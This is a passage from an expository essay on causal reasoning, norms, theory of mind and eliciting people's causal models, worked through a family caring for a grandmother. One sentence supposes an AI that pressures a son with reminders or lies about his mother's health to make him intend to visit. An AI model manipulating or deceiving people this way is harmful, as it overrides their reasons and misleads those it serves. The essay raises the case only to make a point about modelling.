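where s is a stability parameter. At s=1 people would imagine only what happened, and at s=0 they would ignore it. The value that best fitted Quillien and Lucas's new experiments was 0.73. In simple graphs, the strength of a cause is the correlation between cause and outcome across the imagined cases. If c and a are the chances of imagining the two causes, and both are needed, the correlation for the first is

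√( a(1 − c) / (1 − ac) )

Their account uses probabilities, but for the pens we can replace these with normality, set to 0.9 for anyone who is allowed to take a pen and 0.1 for anyone who isn't. The chance of imagining the professor taking a pen is then 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.1 = 0.757, and for the assistant it is 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.9 = 0.973. The table compares the two accounts using these normality values.

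| Situation | Professor, necessity and sufficiency | Assistant, necessity and sufficiency | Professor, correlation | Assistant, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed, professor breaks the rule | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Both needed, both allowed | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Either enough, professor breaks the rule | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| Either enough, both allowed | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

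Both accounts get the directions right for the professor, who is in the same position as Billy. Neither gets the sizes right. In the experiment on rules, breaking the rule raised Billy's rating by 2.24 points when both people were needed and lowered it by 0.93 when either was enough. The necessity and sufficiency formula gives a rise of 0.08 and a fall of 0.80. Other numbers wouldn't help, because the formula always makes the fall at least as large as the rise if the change in normality is the same. Correlation gives a rise of 0.25 and a fall of only 0.02. (These comparisons assume that ratings rise in proportion to strength, whereas Icard and colleagues claim only to predict directions.)

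The accounts disagree about the assistant when either person alone is enough to cause the outcome. The necessity and sufficiency formula gives the assistant a causal strength of 0.90 whether or not the professor has permission. The correlation account gives 0.49 if the professor lacks permission and 0.16 if the professor has it.

The evidence on this point is mixed. Kominsky and colleagues (2015) told people about a player who wins if a coin comes up heads or a roll of two dice is high enough. People gave the coin the same causal rating whether the roll was likely or unlikely to succeed, as the necessity and sufficiency formula implies. But in experiments by Morris and colleagues (2019) and O'Neill and colleagues (2021), people rated a cause higher when the alternative was unlikely, as a correlation measure implies.

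Quillien and Lucas reanalysed nine earlier studies, including one that asked how much each state Joe Biden won in 2020 had caused his victory. Both theories fitted the data well. They then ran four experiments with three or more possible causes, designed to distinguish between the theories, and report that their own matched people's judgments better than the alternatives. The result would be more convincing if it came from researchers who had not developed one of the theories.

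Kirfel and Lagnado, in *Statistical norm effects in causal cognition*, compared Icard and colleagues' formula with a rival hypothesis while controlling for what the agents knew. The results favoured the formula. But in a second experiment, where the cause only made the outcome probable, people's judgments no longer depended on how usual the action was. Few everyday causes guarantee their effects, so frequency alone may affect causal judgments less widely than stories about coins and detectors suggest.

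### Causal thought, blame or the meaning of "cause"

All these formulas assume that normality affects how people think about causes. Hitchcock and Knobe argued in 2009 that it does and should, because identifying the cause of a problem helps people decide what to change, and it usually makes sense to change whatever departed from the norm. The effect is hard to explain by blame, since they also found it for machine parts that fail to work as designed, which nobody would hold morally responsible. Unlikely events have similar effects, though an unlikely roll of the dice breaks no moral rule. The reversal is even harder to explain by blame, because Billy does something worse when he breaks the rule, yet people consider him less of a cause.

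The psychologist Mark Alicke holds that people want to blame a wrongdoer and exaggerate his causal contribution to justify the blame. In his 1992 experiment, a speeding driver had a collision while hurrying home to hide either an anniversary present for his parents or a vial of cocaine. People rated the driver as more of a cause of the collision when he was hiding cocaine. Sytsma later found that people also thought the driver with the cocaine was worse at driving, which would be a legitimate reason to rate him as more of a cause.

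Güver and Kneer (2025), in *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias*, tested whether breaking a rule affects causal judgments even when the rule has nothing to do with the harm. At a festival, a technician launches coloured powder over the crowd, unaware that it can burn. The powder touches a man's cigarette, catches fire and injures several people. In different versions, the man broke no rule, smoked despite a ban, went topless despite a dress code, or refused to wear a green cap for a world record attempt. Among 195 participants, breaking any of the rules raised agreement that he had caused the injuries, by 1.01 standard deviations for the smoking ban, 0.63 for the dress code and 0.45 for the cap. The rules had no detectable effect on whether participants thought he knew of or wanted the injuries.

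This is hard for counterfactual accounts to explain, because the powder would have caught fire even if he had been wearing the cap. Defenders of these accounts could reply that people treat everything a difficult guest does as abnormal and imagine the festival without him, but that would need testing.

When another 287 people saw the version with no rule next to a version with one, the effects of the dress code and the cap disappeared. More than 80% of those who compared the cap version with the version with no rule rated his causal contribution the same in both. Güver and Kneer conclude that the effect is a bias, which people correct when they notice what differs. But the smoking ban still raised ratings by 0.70 standard deviations, and only about a third of the participants treated it as irrelevant. The rule about pens is more like the smoking ban than the cap, because following it would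 have prevented the problem. The experiment therefore shows that a wish to blame can distort causal judgments, but not that all effects of norms are distortions.

Samland and Waldmann suggest that people sometimes hear "Did he cause it?" as a question about who should answer for the outcome. If so, the participants may have known that the pens were symmetrical and used the scale to say that Professor Smith was accountable. This reading is consistent with the cap, since people may hold someone accountable for poor reasons. It also fits a finding by Kirfel and Phillips that people who break a rule unknowingly don't get higher causal ratings. But other theories explain that finding too, because people blame an innocent mistake less and may see it as less abnormal. Sytsma and Livengood go further than Samland and Waldmann and hold that responsibility is part of the ordinary meaning of "cause",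 so people who call the professor the cause are using the word correctly.

More than one of these explanations is probably right. Accountability and blame explain the festival case better than the dice case, and a tendency to imagine normal alternatives explains the dice case better than the green cap case.

### What the equations leave open

Suppose Grandmother falls ill after a neighbour's boy brings her an infection and her son forgets to bring the medicine he promised. Either avoiding the infection or getting the medicine would have kept her well. The boy's visit is normal because children often bring colds, while the son's lapse is abnormal because sons should keep their promises. If the visit has a normality of 0.9 and the lapse 0.1, the necessity and sufficiency formula gives them causal strengths of 0.19 and 0.99. A modeller who asks how much the boy and the son each caused the illness,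 and uses the answers as arrow strengths, will build a model in which the infection hardly matters.

He can avoid this by asking what would have happened if the boy had stayed at home, and what would have happened if the son had remembered. The family can say that she would have been well in both cases, which fits the symmetrical equation. Halpern and Hitchcock separate the two kinds of judgment in the same way. In their account, the equations determine what would follow from an intervention, and the normality ordering only helps determine which event people call the cause. On that view, an SCM can describe the family's beliefs about interventions even if norms are part of causal judgment, but it cannot reproduce their causal verdicts by itself. Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, had to label norm violations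 and intentions as well as causal structure in the 1,093 stories they assembled to test language models against human verdicts.

People care about the missing verdicts. To harm someone is, roughly, to cause them to be worse off, and the family wants nobody to harm Grandmother. If their model has a variable for whether her son harmed her, the equations for infection, medicine and health don't fix its value. On Hitchcock and Knobe's view, the broken promise is part of what makes "yes" the right answer. On Alicke's view, the family may be exaggerating the son's causal role, and an AI that reports the variable's value should correct for that. On Samland and Waldmann's view, the family has two questions, one about causes and one about accountability, and the modeller needs a variable for each. Knobe contrasts two pictures of the mind that lead to this choice. In one, people reason about causes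 much as scientists do, but other factors interfere; in the other, moral considerations are part of the ability itself. If the second picture is right, no version of "harm" that leaves out the family's values will be the one they use.

Norms may also affect answers about what would have happened. Icard and colleagues cite evidence that people asked how a story could have gone differently tend to mention common events and morally good ones. The probability that a healthier Grandmother would come to the wedding was 0.73, averaged over the medicine and the operation. If the daughter disapproves of operating on a woman of ninety, the operation may not come to mind, and she will answer 0.8, the figure for the medicine alone. A modeller who took this answer as a belief about frequencies would conclude that she thinks such operations never happen. But if he asked her how often they happen, she might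 answer correctly. The difference between her answers would then come from what she thinks ought to happen.

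## Other minds inside the model

Whether the son harmed Grandmother depends partly on what was in his mind when he failed to bring the medicine. The family cares about many other facts about people's minds, such as whether Grandmother is lonely and whether she thinks her children have forgotten her. A model of the family's beliefs therefore needs variables for other people's beliefs, desires, intentions and feelings.

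### Working backwards from what people do

The simplest graph of a mind has one arrow from belief to action and another from desire to action. So far, the family's model has treated Grandmother's taking her medicine as an outside input with a probability of 0.7. Suppose instead that she takes it exactly when she believes it helps and wants the help enough to put up with the taste. If the family gives the belief a probability of 0.875 and the desire an independent probability of 0.8, the probability that she takes it is still 0.7. When she leaves the pills in the box, the probability that she doubts the medicine rises from 0.125 to 0.125/0.3, or about 0.42, and the probability that she doesn't want the help enough rises from 0.2 to about 0.67. If she then sincerely tells them that she believes the medicine helps, they can conclude that she doesn't want the help enough to put up with the taste.

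Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, tested a fuller version of this idea, known as the Bayesian theory of mind. Their participants watched cartoons of a hungry student looking for a food truck. In the model, what the student sees (V) depends on the situation (S), his beliefs change from B₀ to B₁ in the light of what he sees, and his action (A) depends on his new beliefs and his desires (D). An observer who sees only the action reasons backwards:

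P(B₀, B₁, D, V, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) × P(B₁ | V, B₀) × P(V | S) × P(B₀, D, S)

Each step the student takes costs him a little, and he usually, but not always, picks the action with the highest expected utility.

In one scenario, a Korean food truck is parked near the student's office. He walks past it, looks behind a building, sees a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People concluded that he likes Mexican food best and had expected to find a Mexican truck behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears in the cartoon.

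Sixteen people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 such scenarios. In a second experiment, 176 people saw only the student's path and judged where three food carts stood. They knew that he preferred Afghan food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and that the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. When he saw the north spot, went to look at the west one and returned north without checking the east, most people judged that the Burmese cart was in the north and the Afghan one in the west. This would mean he left the Burmese cart hoping for something better, found the Afghan cart closed and came back. The table gives the correlations between each model's predictions and people's average judgments.

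| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Student always knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Cues from movement, with no mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The full model did best overall, though movement cues predicted beliefs about as well once Baker and colleagues had fitted the cues' weights to the data. The model's figure of 0.91 for desires is also less impressive than it looks, because it mostly reflects differences between seven types of scenario. People's ratings of desire hardly varied within a type, and the model didn't predict the variation there was.

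Baker and colleagues left five scenarios out of the analysis because no rational student would have behaved as the student in them did. They suggest that people may credit others with more rationality than others have. The family's model can still describe the family's beliefs accurately, since they may well believe Grandmother is more rational than she is. But this is a problem if an AI system uses the model to learn what she wants. In the graph above, pills left in the box mean doubt or dislike, so if she merely forgot them, the system will infer that she probably doesn't want treatment.

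### Zoe, Ali and two bars

The student thinks about trucks, but people also think about what other people think. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues argue in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) that a single Bayesian network can represent what Zoe thinks but not what Zoe thinks Ali thinks, because that requires one inference inside another. Probabilistic programs can nest inferences, but each program describes only one situation. They therefore propose that a theory of mind is like a programming language, in which a person writes a new model for each situation. Their example is memo, a language cognitive scientists already use, which has statements such as "knows", "thinks" and "chooses".

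Suppose Ali picks one of two bars after work, and Zoe wants to meet him but doesn't know which he will pick. With invented numbers, a memo program for Zoe would run as follows:

1. Zoe *thinks* that Ali *chooses* the first bar with probability 0.6.
2. Meeting him is worth 10 to her, so going to the first bar has an expected utility of 6 and going to the second has 4.
3. Zoe *chooses* each bar with probability proportional to e raised to its expected utility. She goes to the first with probability e⁶/(e⁶ + e⁴), or 0.88.
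4. They meet with probability 0.88 × 0.6 + 0.12 × 0.4, or about 0.58.

Suppose Ali goes to the first of two bars 60% of the time, and Zoe wants to meet him but doesn't know which bar he has chosen. Even if she always went to the first bar, they would meet only 60% of the time. But a careless programmer might put both choices into one joint distribution, with Zoe equally likely to go to either bar, and multiply the weight of every outcome in which they meet by e¹⁰ to represent her wish. They would then meet with probability e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + 1), or about 0.99995. Ali would still go to the first bar 60% of the time, but Zoe would almost always go to the same bar as him. The factor should influence her choice only through her belief about where Ali is, but here it makes her choice depend on his actual location.

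Chandra and colleagues show that WebPPL, an ordinary probabilistic programming language, runs a program in which Zoe acts on a location she doesn't know, and predicts a meeting almost every time. Memo rejects such a program because it tracks who chooses each variable and who knows it.

Zoe can also learn about Ali from his choices. Say he works either at City Hall or at the hospital, with equal probability, and goes to the first bar 90% of the time from City Hall but 30% of the time from the hospital. His overall probability of going to the first bar is still 0.6. If she meets him there, the probability that he works at City Hall rises to 0.45/0.6 = 0.75. The probability that he will be at the first bar the next day is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75, so she should go there again.

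A modeller could do all this reasoning separately and enter the results in the table for Zoe's choice. A Bayesian network with 0.88 in the right entry would forecast the first evening correctly, but it would contain none of her reasons. If the first bar raised its prices, someone would have to recalculate that number by hand.

The family needs nested beliefs to judge Grandmother's health from her face. She may put on powder when she is unwell because she thinks it will make her daughter believe she is well. Suppose she does so half the time when unwell and never when well, and that powder always makes her look rested. An unwell Grandmother then looks rested with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and the probability that a rested-looking Grandmother is well falls from 0.986 to 0.93. If she thought her daughter suspected the powder, she might stop using it, and a rested look would again be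 stronger evidence that she is well. An abstraction map for this part of the family's model would need a counterpart for Grandmother's model of her daughter's mind, which may differ from the daughter's actual mind.

Removing statements from memo gives simpler theories of mind. A three-year-old who finds a pencil in a sweet box typically predicts that a friend outside the room will also expect a pencil. A version of memo without "thinks" makes the same prediction, because the closest substitute, "knows", gives the friend access to the box's real contents. The match is suggestive, but Chandra and colleagues assume for the sake of the example that children fail because they can't represent false beliefs. They support the proposal with worked examples and existing findings, and present memo as one candidate among many.

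Other people may also reason badly, and a good model of them should allow for that. *Monolingual Probabilistic Programming Using Generalized Coroutines* (2012) describes a language in which programs can model agents whose own inference is approximate. A family that knows Grandmother jumps to conclusions could use such a program to predict what she will conclude.

### What somebody meant to do

The son may have forgotten the medicine, or he may have decided to stay at home and watch a match. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, distinguish these cases using an SCM and the agent's probabilities and utilities. An action is intended if the agent had an alternative and no alternative had a higher expected utility by the agent's own estimate. Staying at home was therefore intended if the son preferred the match,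 but leaving the medicine behind was unintended if he would have preferred to bring it.

A separate definition covers the outcomes an agent means to affect. Roughly, we suppose that an outcome would be the same whatever the agent did and ask whether the agent would still have a reason to act. For example, two nurses can each give Grandmother a drug that relieves her pain and makes her drowsy. The effort of giving it lowers each nurse's utility by 1 unit. Both nurses value the relief at 10. The first values the drowsiness at −3, while the second, who wants a quiet shift, values it at 8.

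| What would happen anyway | First nurse: give / don't give | Second nurse: give / don't give |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6 / 0 | 17 / 0 |
| Relief | 6 / 10 | 17 / 10 |
| Drowsiness | 6 / −3 | 17 / 8 |
| Both | 6 / 7 | 17 / 18 |

The first nurse would stop giving the drug if the relief were coming anyway, so she intends the relief, and the drowsiness is a side effect. The second nurse would carry on if either outcome were guaranteed and would stop only if both were, so she intends both. To cover cases like hers, the definition uses the smallest set of outcomes that, once guaranteed, removes the reason to act. The two nurses have the same graph and equations and do the same thing to Grandmother, so an SCM without their utilities doesn't distinguish them.

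Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention depends on the modeller's choices. They describe a man who can save George, save Tom and Jim but dirty his new shoes, or do nothing. He saves George. If the modeller compares this only with doing nothing, he intends only to save George. If the modeller also compares it with saving Tom and Jim, he also intends to keep his shoes clean. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow social norms to determine which alternatives to compare. The result also depends on which actions the modeller lists as available. Someone who obeys a gunman acted intentionally if refusing is on the list, but not if it is left out.

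Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blame separately, by how much the act raised the probability of the outcome and how costly the alternative was. Suppose bringing the medicine would have cost the son 2 units, and the constant that scales the importance of cost is 10. If he didn't know whether his mother had an infection, leaving the medicine behind raised the probability that she would be unwell from 0.04 to 0.2, so his degree of blame is 0.16 × (10 − 2)/10, or about 0.13. If he knew about the infection, the probability rose from 0.2 to 1, so his blame is 0.64. The definition can also use the probabilities he *should* have had, for instance if he ignored three messages from his sister. The family's model can then include accountability as a separate variable, though somebody still has to judge what he should have known.

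### Changing somebody's mind

In these definitions, an intention follows from the agent's probabilities and utilities, so the model has no separate intention node to set. A modeller could add a node for whether the son intends to visit, but do(intends to visit) would cut that node off from the son's reasons, which are the usual causes of an intention.

In *An interventionist approach to causation in psychology*, Campbell asks how reasons can be causes on an account like Woodward's. According to Kaiserman (2018), in *Interventionism and mental surgery*, Campbell concludes that the account needs amending for psychology because a "surgical" intervention on a mental state would suspend the person's rational control over it. For example, a son whose intention to visit his mother has been fixed from outside will set off even if she rings to say that she is out, whereas a son whose sister persuaded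 him to go will change his plans.

Persuasion respects a person's reasons but is a poor intervention. If a man's sister tells him that their mother is lonely, he may visit, but he may also ring more often and feel guilty. His other reasons still affect what he does. Eronen, in *Interventionism and the Challenge of Psychological Causation*, argues that interventions in psychology are likely to be both "fat-handed", changing several things at once, and "soft", influencing a variable without cutting its other causes. He adds that researchers can realistically control causes only across groups, and that a result for a group doesn't establish what causes what in any one member.

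Other philosophers are more hopeful. Rescorla, in *An interventionist approach to psychological explanation*, holds that psychology explains behaviour by showing how it would have differed if an intervention had changed the relevant mental states, and draws examples from research on perception. *Interventionism for the Intentional Stance* argues that beliefs and desires can be real causes even if we ascribe them to people only to make sense of what they do. According to *Causation in Psychology by John Campbell*, a review of his 2020 book, Campbell now holds that we can know the causes of someone's thoughts by imagining that person's point of view.

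These positions are compatible to some extent. A counterfactual about a mental state can be true even if nobody can carry out the intervention cleanly, as with counterfactuals about moving the moon. But the family often cares most about how the son's intention changes, because they want him to *want* to visit. An AI that wore him down with reminders, or lied about his mother's health, could set the intention variable to 1 without giving the family what they wanted. To capture their wish, the model has to include what the son's intention depends on as well as its value.

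### One's own choices

The daughter's model also includes the daughter herself. She visits on 60% of the days when her mother is unwell and 20% of the days when her mother is well, because she can often hear over the phone that something is wrong. If a neighbour sees her car outside, the probability that Grandmother is unwell rises from 0.088 to 0.22. If the car isn't there, it falls to 0.05. But staying at home doesn't keep her mother well, so when the daughter decides whether to visit, she has to treat the visit as an intervention, do(visit). This leaves the probability at 0.088 before she takes account of anything she heard on the phone.

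An SCM handles both uses of the variable. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's models, an outside input determines the agent's action, and the agent compares options by setting the action to each value in turn. It is harder to know which of her choices the daughter regards as open. On Monday, she may treat Monday's visit as something to decide and Thursday's as something to predict. She may put a reminder for Thursday in her diary because she expects to forget. By Thursday, that day's visit has become a decision too. A fixed graph of her beliefs would need a rule for when each choice switches between prediction and decision.

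Asking her can also change the answer. If we ask "How likely are you to visit tomorrow?", she may decide then whether to visit instead of estimating a probability.

### Feelings

Researchers have also built graphs for emotions. *Applying Probabilistic Programming to Affective Computing* (Ong, Soh and colleagues, 2019) reviews models in which an event and a person's beliefs and desires lead to an appraisal of the event, which leads to an emotion, which leads to a facial expression. For example, someone who wins a prize feels happy because she wanted it, and surprised if she didn't expect it. People can also reason backwards along these links. In the experiments in *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions* (Wu, Baker and colleagues, 2018), participants used someone's emotional reaction to an outcome to infer what she had wanted, whether or not she had caused the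 outcome.

These graphs describe how ordinary people think about emotions, which is what a model of the family's beliefs needs. But they usually represent an emotion as one number or a short list of numbers. Ong and colleagues point out that rating John's anger 6 out of 7 leaves out whom or what he is angry about, and that his anger may pass or turn into a lifelong resentment. If the family's model has a node for how angry Grandmother is, a value of zero could mean that she has forgiven her son or that she has forgotten him. Setting the node to zero would satisfy the family only if they didn't care which. Ong and colleagues hope that probabilistic programs can represent what an emotion is about.

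It is harder to say what would make a value of such a variable correct. A blood test can settle whether Grandmother has an infection, but there is no agreed test for whether she is in pain or lonely. Her own word is usually the best evidence, though she may play down her pain because of what she thinks her daughter will think. Brain recordings can't simply replace her word. *Neurosurgery for mental conditions and pain* argues against the idea that automated analysis of such recordings can free treatment from the ambiguity of self-reports, because that idea ignores every influence on pain other than activity in brain networks. Chandra and colleagues leave open whether hunger and pain belong to people's theory of mind or to an intuitive biology.

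An abstraction map has to give "she is in pain" a value. One map might set it to 1 when Grandmother's nerves carry certain signals, and another when she would complain if asked. The two maps could agree every time on ordinary days, so the family's past judgments wouldn't be evidence for either. Under the drug that keeps her asleep most of the day, her nerves may still carry the signals although she can't complain, and then the maps would disagree. The family could say they mean whether it hurts, but that doesn't determine which map is correct.

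## Getting a causal model out of a person

Even if the family could say exactly what they mean by "pain" and "well", a modeller would still have to find out which variables, arrows and numbers the family's model contains. Most methods rely on what people say or write. Others infer the model from people's choices, and some use knowledge that a profession has already written down instead of studying an individual.

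### Signed arrows

The political scientist Robert Axelrod described one of the simplest methods in *Structure of Decision* (1976). He drew "cognitive maps" of politicians' beliefs from documents such as the minutes of meetings. A coder does the following:

1. Mark every passage in which the speaker says that one thing affects another.
2. Write down each cause and effect as a concept, merging phrases that mean the same.
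3. Draw an arrow from cause to effect, with a plus if more of one brings more of the other and a minus if it brings less.
4. To find an indirect effect, multiply the signs along the path.

Suppose the daughter says that outings cheer her mother up, which keeps her well, but that her mother also catches infections on them. The path through cheerfulness is positive and the path through infection is negative. The map shows only the sign of each effect, and the daughter didn't say which was larger, so we can't tell from it whether outings are good for her mother overall.

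Coders can disagree about whether two phrases name the same concept, so researchers usually have a second person code the text independently. Speakers also try to persuade their listeners and leave out what everybody already knows. A missing arrow in a cognitive map may therefore only mean that nobody mentioned an effect, whereas in an SCM it means that there is no direct effect.

### Fuzzy weights

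In 1986 the engineer Bart Kosko gave the arrows weights between −1 and 1 and called the result a fuzzy cognitive map. A modeller might write 0.8 for "strongly" and 0.3 for "slightly". Each concept has a level, and the map updates all the levels together. In a common version,

new level = S(sum of weight × current level, over the concept's causes)

where S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1.

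Suppose the daughter's map has four arrows: infection to health (−0.8), medicine to health (0.6), health to outings (0.7) and outings to infection (0.4). Grandmother starts with an infection, and the modeller holds the medicine at 1.

| Concept | Start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Infection | 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Health | 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Outings | 0 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

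In the first step, health becomes S(−0.8 + 0.6) = S(−0.2), or 0.45. In the second, it becomes S(−0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6) = S(0.2), or 0.55.

The 0.55 doesn't mean Grandmother has a 55% chance of being well. The infection fell from 1 to 0.5 in the first step only because nothing was acting on it and S(0) is 0.5. Many modellers instead use tanh, a squeezing function that runs from −1 to 1. With tanh, health ends at almost the same level (0.54), but outings end at −0.14, below their starting level of 0. The daughter never chose between the two functions and would have no reason to prefer either.

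The map isn't an SCM either, though holding the medicine at 1 resembles an intervention. The map has no probability distribution over outside inputs, so there is nothing to update on evidence and no way to work out a counterfactual about a particular illness. A modeller could turn it into an SCM by giving each concept a variable for each step, but would have to ask the daughter how long a step lasts and how much chance is involved. Fuzzy maps are useful for showing people where their assumptions about feedback might lead, as long as nobody reads the levels as forecasts.

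### Building a Bayesian network with an expert

Building a Bayesian network takes more work. Nicholson, Boneh and colleagues (2001), in *A Case Study in Knowledge Discovery and Elicitation*, built one with education researchers to diagnose what schoolchildren misunderstand about decimals. Many children think that 0.4 is smaller than 0.35, for example, because 4 is smaller than 35. The work had four stages:

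1. Choose the variables and their values. One variable had 12 values, most of them for particular misconceptions, and others recorded how many questions of each type a child answered correctly.
2. Draw the arrows. They ran from the misconception to the answers, with none between the answers.
3. Fill in the probabilities. A child whose misconception predicts a right answer might still slip. With a 0.1 chance of a slip per question, the chance of five right answers out of five is 0.9⁵, or 0.59.
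4. Let the experts try cases and compare the network's diagnoses with their own. Revise and repeat until they are satisfied.

The fourth stage exposed a conflict between the experts' judgments and their own numbers. In one version, the network classified all ten children who had one rare misconception as having a more common one. Nicholson and colleagues found that a child's answers often made the experts' diagnosis much more likely but still not the most likely, because so few children had that misconception.

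Van der Gaag and Tabachneck-Schijf (2009) say in *Library-style Ontologies to Support Varying Model Views* that experts, too, tend to misread the graph if they don't know the notation or the idea of probabilistic independence. They also argue that interviews mostly bring out knowledge tied to a particular task. For example, an oncologist staging a cancer can link distant tumours directly to the stage, while a student learning how cancers grow needs the steps by which cells travel through the blood. They recommend building several networks, which fits the suggestion that people build separate small models for separate questions.

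### Ten causes and eleven numbers

The third stage quickly becomes unmanageable as the number of causes grows. A yes-or-no effect with ten yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. In *User-Centered Methods for Rapid Creation and Validation of Bayesian Belief Networks*, Pfautz, Cox and colleagues describe a variable with three values and seven causes with four values each, which needs a table of 49,152 entries. Experts faced with very large tables often told the researchers that "they'd just be making it up".

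The usual shortcut is the noisy-OR assumption, under which each cause that is present gets its own independent chance of producing the effect. If cause i succeeds with probability p_i, and causes outside the model succeed with probability λ, then

P(no effect) = (1 − λ) × the product of (1 − p_i) over the causes that are present

Ten causes now need ten numbers plus λ. Suppose a bad night makes Grandmother look tired with probability 0.5, an infection with probability 0.6, and everything else with probability 0.1. If she has both a bad night and an infection, she looks tired with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.82.

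The assumption fails when causes interact. If each of two drugs makes 2% of patients faint, noisy-OR gives just under 4% for the pair, even if the expert knows that half the patients who take both will faint. The family's rule for health doesn't fit either, because the medicine makes a difference only if Grandmother has an infection. Noisy-OR also implies explaining away, which people do weakly or not at all, so inferences from a network built this way will differ from those of the person who supplied the numbers.

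Pfautz and colleagues report that experts tended to describe causes as acting independently. When causes interacted, the experts and modellers could usually redefine the variables so that the causes acted independently. This is convenient, but some of the variables were therefore created during the modelling session. The observations come from the group's experience across many projects, not from a controlled test, and their company sells software for building such networks.

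### Which questions get the best numbers

To test a way of asking for probabilities, we need to know what the person believes before we ask. Wang, Dash and Druzdzel (2001), in *A Method for Evaluating Elicitation Schemes for Probabilities*, controlled what people had seen by having 28 graduate students play a computer game for half an hour. The students pressed buttons, whose effects were partly random, to move a cat towards a mouse. The program recorded everything each student saw, typically 400 to 800 events. The students then estimated the probabilities in three ways: typing numbers, adjusting the slices of a wheel, and adjusting a bar with a scale.

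Students' estimates were closer to the frequencies they had observed when they used the bar than when they typed (p = 0.03), and the bar also took less time (p = 0.007). The evidence that the wheel was more accurate than typing was weaker (p = 0.07), and the difference in accuracy between the wheel and the bar could easily have been chance. Some of the errors must have come from memory rather than the tools, but each student used all three tools, so forgetting should have affected the results for each tool about equally.

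Structured protocols control the whole interview, mainly to reduce overconfidence and the influence of the first number somebody mentions. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts first privately give a lowest, a highest and a best value, and say how sure they are that the truth lies in the range. They then discuss their answers and make a second private estimate. SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, also starts with private judgments, but a facilitator then helps the group agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion.

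Roger Cooke's method tests experts on questions whose answers the researchers know. If an expert gives ranges that she considers 90% likely to contain the truth, about nine in ten should contain it. Experts whose ranges are narrow and contain the truth at the right rate get more weight in the combined answer. Abigail Colson and Cooke reported in 2017 that these weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies on the same test questions used to set the weights. On questions not used to set them, Cooke's weights gave answers that were more precise but statistically less accurate than those from equal weights.

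These scores measure whether experts are right about the world, not whether the model matches their beliefs. A formal version of the family's world model should include the daughter's mistaken belief about draughts as well as her correct one about medicine. Cooke's method would give her answers less weight because of the mistake, and a SHELF discussion might lead her to abandon the belief. Wang and colleagues' test is closer to what the modeller needs, but it works only for beliefs that people have just formed at a computer that recorded everything.

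### Working backwards from choices

If the daughter acts on beliefs that she can't put into words, her choices may reveal them. Suppose she opens her mother's window on 20% of days. We assume that she values the fresh air at 1 and her mother's not catching an infection at 10, and that she believes an open window raises the risk of infection by d. We also assume that she chooses each option with probability proportional to e raised to its value. The odds of opening the window are then

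0.2/0.8 = e^(1 − 10d)

which gives d = 0.24. If avoiding an infection is worth 20 to her, the same behaviour gives d = 0.12. Her choices reveal only how much the believed risk matters to her, and we need to know her values to separate the belief from them.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, applied this idea to longer sequences of actions. They gave people tasks with known goals and assumed that each person chose nearly the best actions given their beliefs about what those actions would do. An algorithm searched for the beliefs that made the recorded actions most probable. One task is not enough, because a belief that every action leads straight to the goal can explain anything a person does. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several tasks, and sometimes considered only beliefs in which each action had an outcome that some real action could produce.

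Twelve people tested the method by playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft. They crashed often, and the algorithm inferred that they believed the game ran more slowly than it did. A program then worked out where each player expected a button press to take the craft and chose the action that would actually take it there. With this help, players landed successfully more often, and their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a 7-point scale.

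Reddy and colleagues took this as a sign that they had found the players' beliefs, but they had no independent record of those beliefs to check against. The help also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which would probably make the game easier even for a player with correct beliefs and slow reactions. The fitted models had at most seven adjustable numbers in tasks like this one, fewer than the 13 needed for the family's network of five yes-or-no variables.

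### Why behaviour can't settle the question

Reddy and colleagues knew the players' goals and assumed a particular link between beliefs and actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what behaviour can reveal when we know neither a person's goals nor how rational she is. They describe a person by a reward function R, which says how good each action is in each situation, and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy π, the actions she takes. Her biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs all belong to the planner. An observer who knows the entire policy must find a pair for which

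p(R) = π

For any R at all, some planner satisfies this equation, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce π. So even a complete record of the daughter's behaviour leaves her goals unknown. At least three explanations always fit:

- She wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, and always succeeds.
- She wants to avoid doing what she does, and always fails.

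Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation would not rule these out, because a short program can construct each of them from the policy, which makes them close to the simplest available. A realistic account of a person's goals and biases takes more description. Even if we have a realistic account, reversing both the goals and the planner gives an opposite account that is about equally simple. Their measure of simplicity depends on the choice of programming language, so this part of the argument holds only for "reasonable" languages, which have no agreed definition.

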